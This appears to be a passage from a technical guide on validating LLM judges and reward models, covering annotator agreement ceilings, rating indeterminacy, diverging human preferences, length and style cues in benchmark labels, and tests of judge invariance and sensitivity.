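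That may be true, but 30 responses are too few to establish it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, recommends reporting confidence intervals. Here the annotators agreed on 21 of the 30 responses, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for their kappa is 0.06 to 0.73. These figures are consistent with a judge that is far better or far worse than an annotator.

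Even with a large sample, a low human baseline can hide serious errors. Suppose that annotators are evenly divided on 60% of items and unanimous on the other 40%, which gives the same 70% agreement. A judge that gets every unanimous item right matches a random annotator on 70% of items, while one that gets a quarter of them wrong matches on 60%. In a sample of 30 items, that is a difference of three items.

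*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines this problem for classifiers in general. When the probability behind each label is close to 60%, any classifier's expected score is about 60%, and a score above 80% on 100 or more items is almost impossible. In the paper's experiments, models outscored people on such uncertain items but did much worse than people on items with clear labels. Averaging over both kinds of item would hide this weakness.

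A better check is to score the evaluator on the items where the annotators agree. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how chatbots respond when users tell them they are wrong. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each response in four ways, including whether the chatbot maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of these.

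Across all four classifications, the judge agreed with the first expert 82.2% of the time, and the two experts agreed 77.5% of the time. For the classification of what happened to the original claim, these rates were 70.9% and 69.0%, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues infer from these kappas that much of the difficulty comes from fine distinctions between categories. But when both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time.

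The two findings look contradictory because they come from different samples. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses that both had labelled, and the judge matched them on 31 of those. Even if the judge also matched the first expert on all 31 disputed responses, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 69 for the second expert. The judge appears to equal the experts only because it did better on the other 220 responses. When the team merged the four categories into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. Its two-category labels are therefore much more trustworthy than its four-category ones, a difference that the similar kappas did not show.

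### Reliability coefficients from test theory

Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with errors in test scores, also has a ceiling. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and defines reliability as the share of variation in observed scores that comes from true differences. In this theory, no measure can correlate with a test score more strongly than the square root of that score's reliability. The upper limit derived above is the same result for two-option labels. If the two labels are equally common, 2*A* − 1 is the correlation between two annotators, and its square root is the highest correlation an evaluator could have with either of them.

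Researchers have also begun to apply the theory's reliability coefficients to LLM judges. Some of these coefficients need only the judge's own verdicts, which appeals to developers without human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why they cannot replace those labels. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu chose which claims to include, so the correct verdicts were known without annotation error. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and 180 of its replies were usable.

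The first coefficient, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one line of a checklist tend to satisfy the others. For *K* lines with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is approximately

*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

KR-20 was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct verdicts (0.523), although the judge had made errors on 4.7% of the lines. Both values were low because Zhu had chosen the claims in each answer at random, so the lines had an average correlation of only 0.098. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

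The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. Independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The sample is also small, with usable answers to only 13 questions, so Zhu does not claim that a judge's errors leave KR-20 unchanged in general. The argument depends on the design of the coefficient, which cannot separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers when the data come from one judge and one prompt.

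The other two coefficients concern decisions to pass or fail an answer. With a pass mark of six claims out of ten, the judge's decisions were 90.0% accurate. The dependability index, which readers can mistake for accuracy, was 0.516 for the judge and 0.541 for the correct verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, an estimate of how often decisions match true scores, was 0.759 for the judge and 0.750 for the correct verdicts, so the judge appeared slightly better than a scorer that never errs. The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and counts sampling variation as error. It is useful for predicting whether an answer would pass a different checklist, but not for determining whether the judge applied this one correctly.

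Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels as well as on the judge's verdicts, and reporting the judge's two error rates separately. Here the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which to rewrite first.

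## Items with more than one defensible label

The ceiling on an evaluator's accuracy depends on how many annotators choose each label for an item, but not on why they choose it. Suppose ten people compare two answers to the question about weeds between paving stones. Six choose the answer that recommends boiling water, and four choose the one that recommends a weedkiller gel. One of those four may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have taken the question to mean getting rid of the weeds permanently, which boiling water often fails to do. The other two may have thought both answers were fine and picked the gel only because they had to choose one.

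The majority label is "water", so an evaluator that prefers the gel is marked wrong, although only the misclick was a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it more than one label. They argue that the standard check can lead developers to choose the wrong judge when many items are indeterminate.

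### Lapses, readings and forced picks

A lapse is a label the annotator would take back after a careful second look. Attention checks and majority votes help remove lapses.

Even careful people can read the same question differently. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Developers can add context and sharpen definitions, but Guerdan concedes in notes on the released code that this rarely removes all the indeterminacy from properties like helpfulness. People who understand a question the same way can also disagree on principle.

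A forced-choice question makes annotators select one option, even when they find several reasonable. A response-set question has them mark every reasonable option, so someone who finds both answers about weeds acceptable would mark both instead of breaking the tie arbitrarily.

### From reasonable answers to recorded votes

Guerdan and colleagues combine the three sources of disagreement in one formula. For a single item, the recorded votes are

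O = F(Eθ)

The symbol θ (theta) is a list of shares, one for each set of answers an annotator might find reasonable after careful thought. E is a table of lapse probabilities, which turns those considered sets into the sets annotators endorse in practice. F is a table of tiebreaking probabilities that give the chance that someone who endorses a particular set picks each option in it. O is the resulting share of votes for each option. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the full model and assumes that E and F are the same for all annotators.

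Suppose a larger group of annotators answers the question about weeds. They lapse 10% of the time, and each lapse is equally likely to lead to either of the other two sets. Those who endorse both answers pick the water three times in four.

| Answers endorsed | After careful thought (θ) | After lapses (Eθ) | Chance of picking water (F) | Votes for water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only water | 20% | 22% | 100% | 22% |
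| Only gel | 20% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Either | 60% | 56% | 75% | 42% |

The water wins by 64% to 36%, although most people would have accepted either answer.

A developer cannot infer θ from the votes alone. The water would get the same 64% of votes if 64% of people accepted only the water and the rest only the gel, or if everyone accepted both and picked the water 64% of the time. With more annotators, the developer could estimate the 64% more precisely but still could not distinguish these cases.

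Knowing how people break ties would not be enough either. Without lapses, the share of votes for the water is *w* + 0.75*e*, where *w* is the share of people who accept only the water and *e* is the share who accept either. Setting this equal to 0.64 gives one equation with two unknowns, which holds for *w* = 0.64 and *e* = 0 but also for *w* = 0.04 and *e* = 0.80.

Guerdan and colleagues call a task underspecified when it has fewer options than possible response sets. They prove that, even without lapses, θ can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified. The question about weeds is underspecified because it has two options and three possible response sets. Adding the option "either is reasonable", with an instruction to choose it whenever both are, would make the task fully specified.

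An ordinary tie option is not a substitute, because a tie means the two responses are equally good, whereas an annotator may think the water is better for one reader and the gel for another. Zheng and colleagues also told their MT-Bench annotators to declare ties sparingly, which pushes people who see a case for both responses toward picking a winner.

### Two judges with misleading accuracies

Suppose annotators answer "Is this comment toxic?" with yes or no for 100 comments. They find only "yes" reasonable for 20 comments and only "no" reasonable for 40. The other 40 are rude remarks that might be banter between friends, so either answer is reasonable. When annotators must choose one answer for these, they give the comments the benefit of the doubt and answer "no".

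A strict judge always agrees with the annotators about which answers are reasonable, but it answers "yes" when a comment is doubtful. A lenient judge treats "no" as the only reasonable answer to those doubtful comments.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the forced choices | 60% | 100% |
| Comments with the same reasonable answers as the annotators | 100 | 60 |
| Comments for which "yes" is reasonable (60 according to annotators) | 60 | 20 |

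The strict judge has low accuracy even though its labels match the annotators' in substance, while the lenient judge misses a second acceptable answer on 40 comments and still has perfect accuracy.

Which judge is more useful depends on the purpose. If a website wants to hide every comment that people could reasonably call toxic, the strict judge hides the right 60 and the lenient judge misses 40 of them. If the website wants to hide only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading, the lenient judge hides the right ones and the strict judge hides 40 too many. The strict judge could serve the second policy if the website asked it for all reasonable answers, because it can identify the doubtful comments. The lenient judge could not serve the first policy whether it was asked for one answer or for all reasonable answers.

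### The published experiment

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 real-world rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs as judges. They compared the judge selected by standard validation, which uses forced-choice labels, against the one selected by their response-set method. In the most extreme case they report, the standard choice performed 31% worse. In an example from the notes on the code, forced-choice validation ranked the best judge, GPT o3-Mini, fourth.

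"Worse" here means worse in later use, which the framework measures in two ways. Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge's and the annotators' labels lead to the same decision, such as allowing or hiding a comment. Estimation bias is the difference between the judge's and the annotators' estimates of how common something is, such as toxic responses or wins for one system. For the hypothetical website that hides anything people could reasonably call toxic, the lenient judge has a decision consistency of 60% and an estimation bias of −40 percentage points.

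The earlier version of the paper includes a case study that shows how much can depend on the missing information. It uses Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. The available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one category. Nobody had asked the people in this category whether "toxic" would also have been reasonable, so the team tried several values for the probability, β, that they would have said yes. The table gives the decision consistency of two of the five judges in that study:

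| β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest accuracy against the majority label in every column, because β does not affect the forced choices. It was the best choice up to β = 0.2 but a poor one from 0.3 onward. The extremes in the second row suggest that Mistral Small treated nearly every comment as toxic. If so, it would match people perfectly once their response sets also made nearly every comment count as toxic, but that match would not be evidence that it can tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

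The code for the published version also has a parameter for reconstructing response sets from forced choices, so the size of a judge's disadvantage can depend on an assumption about what people would have marked. A developer can replace this assumption with data by collecting both forced choices and response sets on a sample of items. The notes on the code recommend about 100 items as enough to reconstruct the rest reasonably well. Without such a sample, a developer can try a range of parameter values, as in the case study, and see whether the ranking of judges changes.

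Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true response sets. Accuracy became an unreliable way to choose a judge when the task was underspecified and people and judges broke ties in opposite directions. Lapses mattered less, even when 30% of human ratings contained one, because the team scored every judge against the same affected labels. The team assumed that the judges themselves had no lapses. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) document in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges are inconsistent with themselves, so real lapses may distort the choice of judge more than the simulated ones did.

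Of the improvements simulated, rewriting the options to specify the task fully required the fewest ratings. One rating per item then led to judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on an underspecified task.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

The examples so far assume that many disagreements are not mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined this assumption for pairs of chatbot responses, using individual annotators' labels from two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least 10,000 pairs. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two responses' scores as a preference.

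Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Forced tiebreaks probably don't explain these strong disagreements, because someone who thought both responses were fine could have recorded a tie or a slight preference.

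Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table gives the most common ones. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
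| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible interpretations. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got a 356-word answer from one model and a 53-word answer from the other. Which answer someone prefers depends on how much they want to read.

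The researchers conclude that factors such as these influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements therefore reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reasonable cause will usually find one, even if an annotator was not paying attention. The category for errors covers errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, rather than lapses by the annotators. Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 disagreements from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 and 0.58, so the percentages are approximate. Asking the annotators to label the same pairs again would test the second claim more directly.

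Disagreement of this kind is a problem for reward models because they give each response a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict each response's aggregated 1-to-5 rating in HelpSteer2. When annotators agreed on a winner, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. When most annotators called a tie, they differed by 0.86. The difference was 1.22 on all pairs with diverging preferences, and 1.34 on those where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. They describe the model as treating divided pairs much like agreed ones, though 1.22 is about midway between the figures for a tie and for agreement. The figure for strong disagreements is closer to the one for agreement. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to satisfy one group of users on questions that divide people.

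LLM judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently name a winner even when people disagree. This penalises chatbots that refuse a borderline request or ask what an unclear one means. The researchers propose detecting divisive prompts and removing them from the benchmark. The remaining verdicts are easier to interpret, but the benchmark no longer tests how a chatbot handles those prompts.

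### Recording more than one answer

Response sets retain the most information about each annotator, but they may take more work to collect. Guerdan writes that marking every reasonable option may be quicker than choosing one when there are only two or three options, and slower when there are many, but that this needs more research.

The format of the question also affects how well LLMs find doubtful items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests this on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark in which each item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the models nearly always chose the one the benchmark labels acceptable, and a panel of three found only 11% of the doubtful pairs. Models that rated each sentence separately found 38% to 52% of them but raised more false alarms.

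When developers collect response sets, counting a judge's verdict as correct whenever it falls within the set that people marked can hide a bias toward one system. Suppose that system X is clearly better on 20 of 100 prompts and system Y on another 20, while either verdict is reasonable on the other 60. A judge that picks X on all 60 would never give an unreasonable verdict, but its verdicts would give X a win rate of 80%. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing how often people and the judge include each option. If 60% of annotators include "X is better" and the judge includes it in nine runs out of ten, the squared error is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. In the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, selecting judges by the average of such errors yielded much better judges than selecting them by forced-choice measures.

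A label distribution is simpler to collect, because the developer only has to keep the votes instead of reducing them to a majority. The developer can then run the judge several times and compare its distribution of verdicts with the human one. For developers who have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. But a distribution built from forced choices still mixes tiebreaks with real preferences, and it needs many annotators per item. If people divide 60 to 40 on an item, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, which makes the item look settled.

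Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models by training them to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Two responses can then have similar average scores but very different spreads, and the wider spread indicates that people disagree about that response. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

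Neither approach records who disagrees with whom. If 70 of 100 labels come from one group of annotators and 30 from another, a judge that matches the first group 95% of the time and the second 55% has an overall accuracy of 83%. Scoring each group separately would reveal the difference, but the developer would need to know in advance which groups matter, and scores for small groups are imprecise.

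### When a decision needs one answer

A developer may reply that none of this helps with a decision that has only two outcomes, such as whether a website should show or hide a comment, or whether a company should release a model.

Guerdan and colleagues use a threshold, τ (tau). An item counts as toxic if more than a share τ of annotators include "toxic" among the reasonable answers. If 30% do, a website that hides toxic comments would hide this one at a threshold of 0.25 and show it at 0.5. The Civil Comments dataset uses 0.5, but the right value depends on whether it is worse to hide harmless comments or to show harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues note that some developers want a chatbot to refuse a request if any users think it should, which means a threshold close to zero. An evaluator that correctly followed this policy would score badly against majority labels.

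The developer's reply is right when a written policy already settles the doubtful cases. If the website's rules permit rude banter between friends and the annotators have enough context to recognise it, each comment has one correct label, and accuracy is a suitable measure. The reply also holds when the decision is the same under any plausible threshold. Suppose a company will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its responses are toxic. If the estimates are 2% under a lenient threshold and 4% under a strict one, the company can release the model without resolving the disagreement. If they are 2% and 9%, the company has to decide which threshold it is prepared to defend, even if it has a more accurate judge.

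## Labels that length and style can predict

Suppose each pair in a test set contains one answer from an experienced gardener and one from a beginner. Experienced gardeners write more, so annotators choose the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs. The rule "prefer the longer response" is then 80% accurate, even though it uses no knowledge of gardening. An LLM judge with the same accuracy might be using such knowledge, or it might just be picking longer answers.

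Length, headings, bullet points and punctuation are surface features, which a program can measure without assessing the quality that the labels are meant to record. Surface features can predict labels because people like them or because of how a developer built the pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, paired correct code with buggy code, refusals with harmful answers, and GPT-4 Turbo's responses with those of a much weaker model. Each response's label came from its role in the pair, and people then checked the pairs by hand. Labels assigned this way can be correct and still be easy to predict from surface features.

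### Predictors that use only the surface

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a preprint from August 2026, measures how well surface features predict the labels that researchers use to validate evaluators. For each label set, the team trained three simple predictors on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, rotating the held-out fifth until they had tested every item. The first predictor uses only the number of words in a response. The second uses ten counts and rates, covering punctuation, line breaks, digits, capital letters, hedges such as "might" and sweeping words such as "always". The third uses strings of three to five characters. None of them receives the user's prompt.

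The pairs came from MT-Bench, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Label set | Source of labels | Pairs | Surface-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 3,981 | 54.7% |

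The predictors do use some content, since five characters are enough to spell "sorry". In 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, the better response is a refusal or another harmless answer. In the other 250, the better response answers a harmless request and the worse one refuses. A rule that always preferred the refusal would therefore be right on up to two-thirds of the safety pairs without looking at the request, even though whether refusing is correct depends on the request.

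The team also ran the predictors on a dataset that some of its members had helped build, in which the preferred responses fall within a narrow range of lengths. Surface features predicted the right label for 99.6% of the pairs. Even if a judge matched nearly every label in this dataset, that would not show that it assesses anything except length.

The preprint's figures do not support its argument that the public sets look sound when a predictor sees one response at a time and that the problem appears only with pairs. The preprint compares kappas for single responses with accuracies for pairs. On RewardBench, the best kappa was 0.303 for single responses and 0.249 for pairs. On MT-Bench, the two kappas were 0.300 and 0.348.

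The predictors also transferred poorly between sets. The team could test only two of the 20 pairings of a predictor with another set, because the sets in the other pairings did not share enough label categories. The kappas in those two tests were 0.157 and 0.109, so most of what the predictors had learned was specific to one set. An LLM judge that never trained on MT-Bench votes may not have learned patterns specific to them, so the 67.4% does not estimate how much of a judge's accuracy comes from style. A reward model trained on one part of a preference dataset and scored on another can learn such patterns, just as the predictors could.

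### Shorter responses in RewardBench

The response labelled better is longer in 40.3% of RewardBench pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* concludes that the rule "prefer the shorter response" is right on the other 59.7%. It attributes this to a constraint that the response labelled better could not be longer than the other, which it says reversed the usual bias toward length. But that constraint would have ruled out the 40.3% of pairs in which the better response is longer. Lambert and colleagues describe matching lengths for one subset of 95 pairs, by picking two models whose responses had nearly the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters).

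A likelier cause is how the other subsets were built. A refusal is usually shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with, and a reference solution to a mathematics problem may be shorter than a model's failed attempt. Suppose that all 490 refusals of harmful requests and all 447 reference solutions were the shorter response in their pairs, and that all 250 answers to harmless requests were longer than the refusals. If length were uninformative in the remaining 1,798 pairs, picking the shorter response would be right on 61.5% of the whole set. The real pairs are surely less uniform, but this is close to the measured figure.

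The 59.7% may also be too high, because it counts every pair of equal length as a correct answer for the rule. RewardBench has 984 pairs of computer programs, and Lambert and colleagues note that the correct and buggy versions often differ by only one or two tokens. If a tenth of the benchmark's pairs were equally long and the rule chose at random on those, its accuracy would drop to about 55%.

### Length as a bias and as a sign of quality

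People tend to prefer longer responses in several widely used datasets. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that ranking responses by length alone puts the preferred one first 61% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 59% in OpenAI's WebGPT and 67% in SHP, a set of Reddit preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites estimates of 57% for Chatbot Arena and 58% for PRISM, which also collects chatbot preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the bias in its data "consistent but modest". A bias this size could easily change which of two similar evaluators scores higher, but it could not alone produce 85% accuracy.

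An evaluator that rewards length may be partly measuring helpfulness. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long responses, argues that longer responses often contain more useful information, and its rejected responses are more often short. The MT-Bench annotators were told to ignore length, yet their votes were the easiest to predict from surface features. The team that ran the predictors had expected human votes to be harder to predict than other labels, and it could not determine whether people were rewarding length itself.

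*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality. It compared outputs written to three levels of quality, and the output intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human judges picked the output intended to be better only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended ranking 32 percentage points more often. The researchers then reversed which output in each pair was longer and had returning annotators judge the pairs again. This did not isolate a bias toward length, perhaps because changing a response's length also changes its content.

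Length and style predict labels especially well when a model has written both the better and the worse response. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, asked models to write summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. For GPT-4o, the association between intended score and length was 0.978, where 1 means that the summary meant to score higher was always longer. When people compared summaries, they cared more about whether a summary kept the intent and formality of the original post than about length. A developer who used GPT-4o's intended scores as labels would be testing evaluators mostly on length.

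Other features of style can predict preferences without causing them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a base model. They tended to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter (correlation −0.59). Most of this association came from the 40 pairs written by GPT models, so annotators may have been responding to something else about those models' stories.

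### Validation power

A developer can allow for surface features by reporting how well they predict the labels alongside the evaluator's accuracy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* turns this into a measure of the label set called validation power:

validation power = human ceiling − accuracy of the best surface-only predictor

The preprint expresses both terms as kappas. For pairs in random order, this only doubles the result. The table shows an evaluator with 80% accuracy on two invented sets:

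| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 90% | 82% |
| Best surface-only predictor | 55% | 78% |
| Validation power | 35 points | 4 points |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Evaluator's lead over the predictor | 25 points | 2 points |

On set 1, the evaluator must be using something about the responses that the predictor does not capture, so its accuracy is fairly strong evidence that it does more than measure style. On set 2, it could have got nearly all of its accuracy from surface features. A two-point lead could also be due to chance, even on 1,500 pairs.

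Validation power depends on which predictors a developer tries. The calculated value is an upper limit, because a better predictor of the same kind could only lower it. The human ceiling is usually uncertain too.

The preprint does not estimate human ceilings for the public sets, so it reports no validation power for them. A rough estimate is possible for MT-Bench, because Zheng and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other on 81% of first-turn votes, excluding ties. That puts the ceiling between 81% and about 89%, and subtracting 67.4% leaves a validation power of roughly 14 to 22 points. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 85% of such votes, so surface features of this kind probably do not explain all of its agreement. The comparison is approximate because the two studies did not use exactly the same votes.

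Low validation power does not prove that an evaluator relies on style. To find out, a developer can split the items by whether the surface-only predictor was right. On 100 pairs from set 2, the predictor is right on 78 and wrong on 22. Two judges could both be 80% accurate with very different results on each group:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the predictor is right (78 pairs) | 62 | 76 |
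| Correct where the predictor is wrong (22 pairs) | 18 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Judge A does about equally well on both groups. Judge B nearly always gives the same verdict as the predictor, so it is probably relying on the same features or closely related ones. But the second group is small when the predictor is accurate, so a developer may have to collect more such pairs.

### Crossing styles in RM-Bench

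Liu and colleagues built this kind of split into RM-Bench. They obtained a better and a worse response to each of 1,327 prompts. In mathematics and code, for example, GPT-4o wrote several answers, and the team used known answers or software tests to pick a correct and an incorrect one. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

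Comparing each better response with each worse one then gives nine combinations per prompt. In the benchmark's three "normal" combinations, both responses have the same style. The better response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" combinations, and the worse response has it in the three "hard" ones. An evaluator that always picks the more elaborate style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong, so its average across the two groups would be 50%.

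Two models from the original 2024 results show how much a single accuracy figure can conceal:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The two models' averages are almost identical, but the first strongly favoured elaborate responses and the second leaned toward plain ones. A benchmark with mostly easy pairs would have made the first look far better.

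Crossing styles helps explain why surface features predicted only 54.7% of RM-Bench's labels. The test used 3,981 pairs, three per prompt, so it apparently compared only responses written in the same style. A small length cue remains even within a style. Among the detailed plain-text chat responses, the correct ones average 351 tokens and the incorrect ones 406, so preferring the shorter response may work slightly better than chance.

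### Correcting win rates for length

Comparing systems by win rate has the same problem, because a system can win more often by writing longer responses. People who want a high score can also deliberately exploit an evaluator's preferences, so an evaluator may become less accurate once they have a stake in its verdicts.

In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a system's responses with those of a baseline. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the system, the prompt and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the system's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

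Suppose a judge prefers a system on 60% of prompts. The odds of a win are 1.5 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of this in the regression, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

Later in 2024, Chatbot Arena published a similar correction for human votes that covered Markdown formatting as well as length. Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated benchmark, also offers results that control for both. AlpacaEval's older length correction remained in use. *PIKA* (2025), a project on training data for chatbots, reported that one of its models had an AlpacaEval win rate of 31.01% with the correction and 30.32% without it, a small difference.

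These corrections are too strong if longer responses win partly because they are better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two methods that weakened the link between length and a reward model's scores. Both methods lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

Too strong a correction can also reverse the bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data by length alone, and the resulting model was right on 72.0% of hard pairs but only 46.3% of easy ones. The researchers used this model as a baseline for their own method and had not tuned it to work well, so the result shows how a length correction can fail but doesn't establish how well the best one would work.

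### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* edits the text that judges evaluate to test whether they respond to the construct. Testing a label set for surface cues does not show whether a particular judge does. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style, and change it when an edit changes the construct. The preprint defines invariance as the share of verdicts that stay the same after style edits, and sensitivity as the share that change after construct edits.

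Neither invariance nor sensitivity is useful without the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has 100% invariance and 0% sensitivity, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has the opposite scores. Both judges would average 50%, so the preprint argues against combining the two measures into one score.

The construct in the experiment is overclaiming, or stating more than the evidence supports. For example, in the sentence "In this trial, boiling water appeared to kill some weeds," changing "some" to "all" broadens the claim, and changing "appeared to kill" to "killed" strengthens it. Moving "in this trial" to the end changes only the style.

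The team used seven types of construct edit, four for scope and three for strength, and five types of style edit. One language model wrote the edits. A model from a different family checked that the facts were unchanged, that the edit was of the intended type and that the length had changed by no more than 10%. The judges came from other model families.

People made the final decision on whether an edit had changed the construct. Three paid annotators read all 478 pairs of sentences with the supporting evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original. They decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers excluded any type of edit for which average agreement between pairs of annotators was below 75%, a threshold they had set before collecting the labels. They also removed sentence pairs for which the majority of annotators did not see the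 intended effect. This left 246 of the 288 construct edits and 96 of the 190 style edits.

The annotators agreed 85.2% of the time overall, but agreement fell below the required level for two types of style edit, both of which made sentences longer. Agreement was 68.9% on padding and 40.4% on added explanations, partly because one annotator thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim. The invariance figures therefore cover formatting, formality and word order, but not length.

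### Results for seven judges

The researchers converted each judge's graded scores into verdicts by choosing a cutoff at which that judge's invariance was at least 90%.

| Judge | Verdict held after style edit | Verdict moved after construct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95.8% | 30.9% |
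| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

Even the most sensitive judge missed more than two in five of the changes that the annotators recognised. Llama 4 Scout missed nine out of ten, yet it would have tied for first if the judges had been ranked on consistency alone.

The exact order is less certain. A stricter cutoff raises invariance but lowers sensitivity, and the two judges with the highest invariance also had the lowest sensitivity. GLM-4.7-Flash's scores allowed only two usable cutoffs, so a finer scale might have given it a better balance. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded items again, it repeated its score on only 41% of them. This randomness can look like sensitivity, but it probably explains only a small part of the 56.1%, because the judge changed just 8.3% of its verdicts after style edits.

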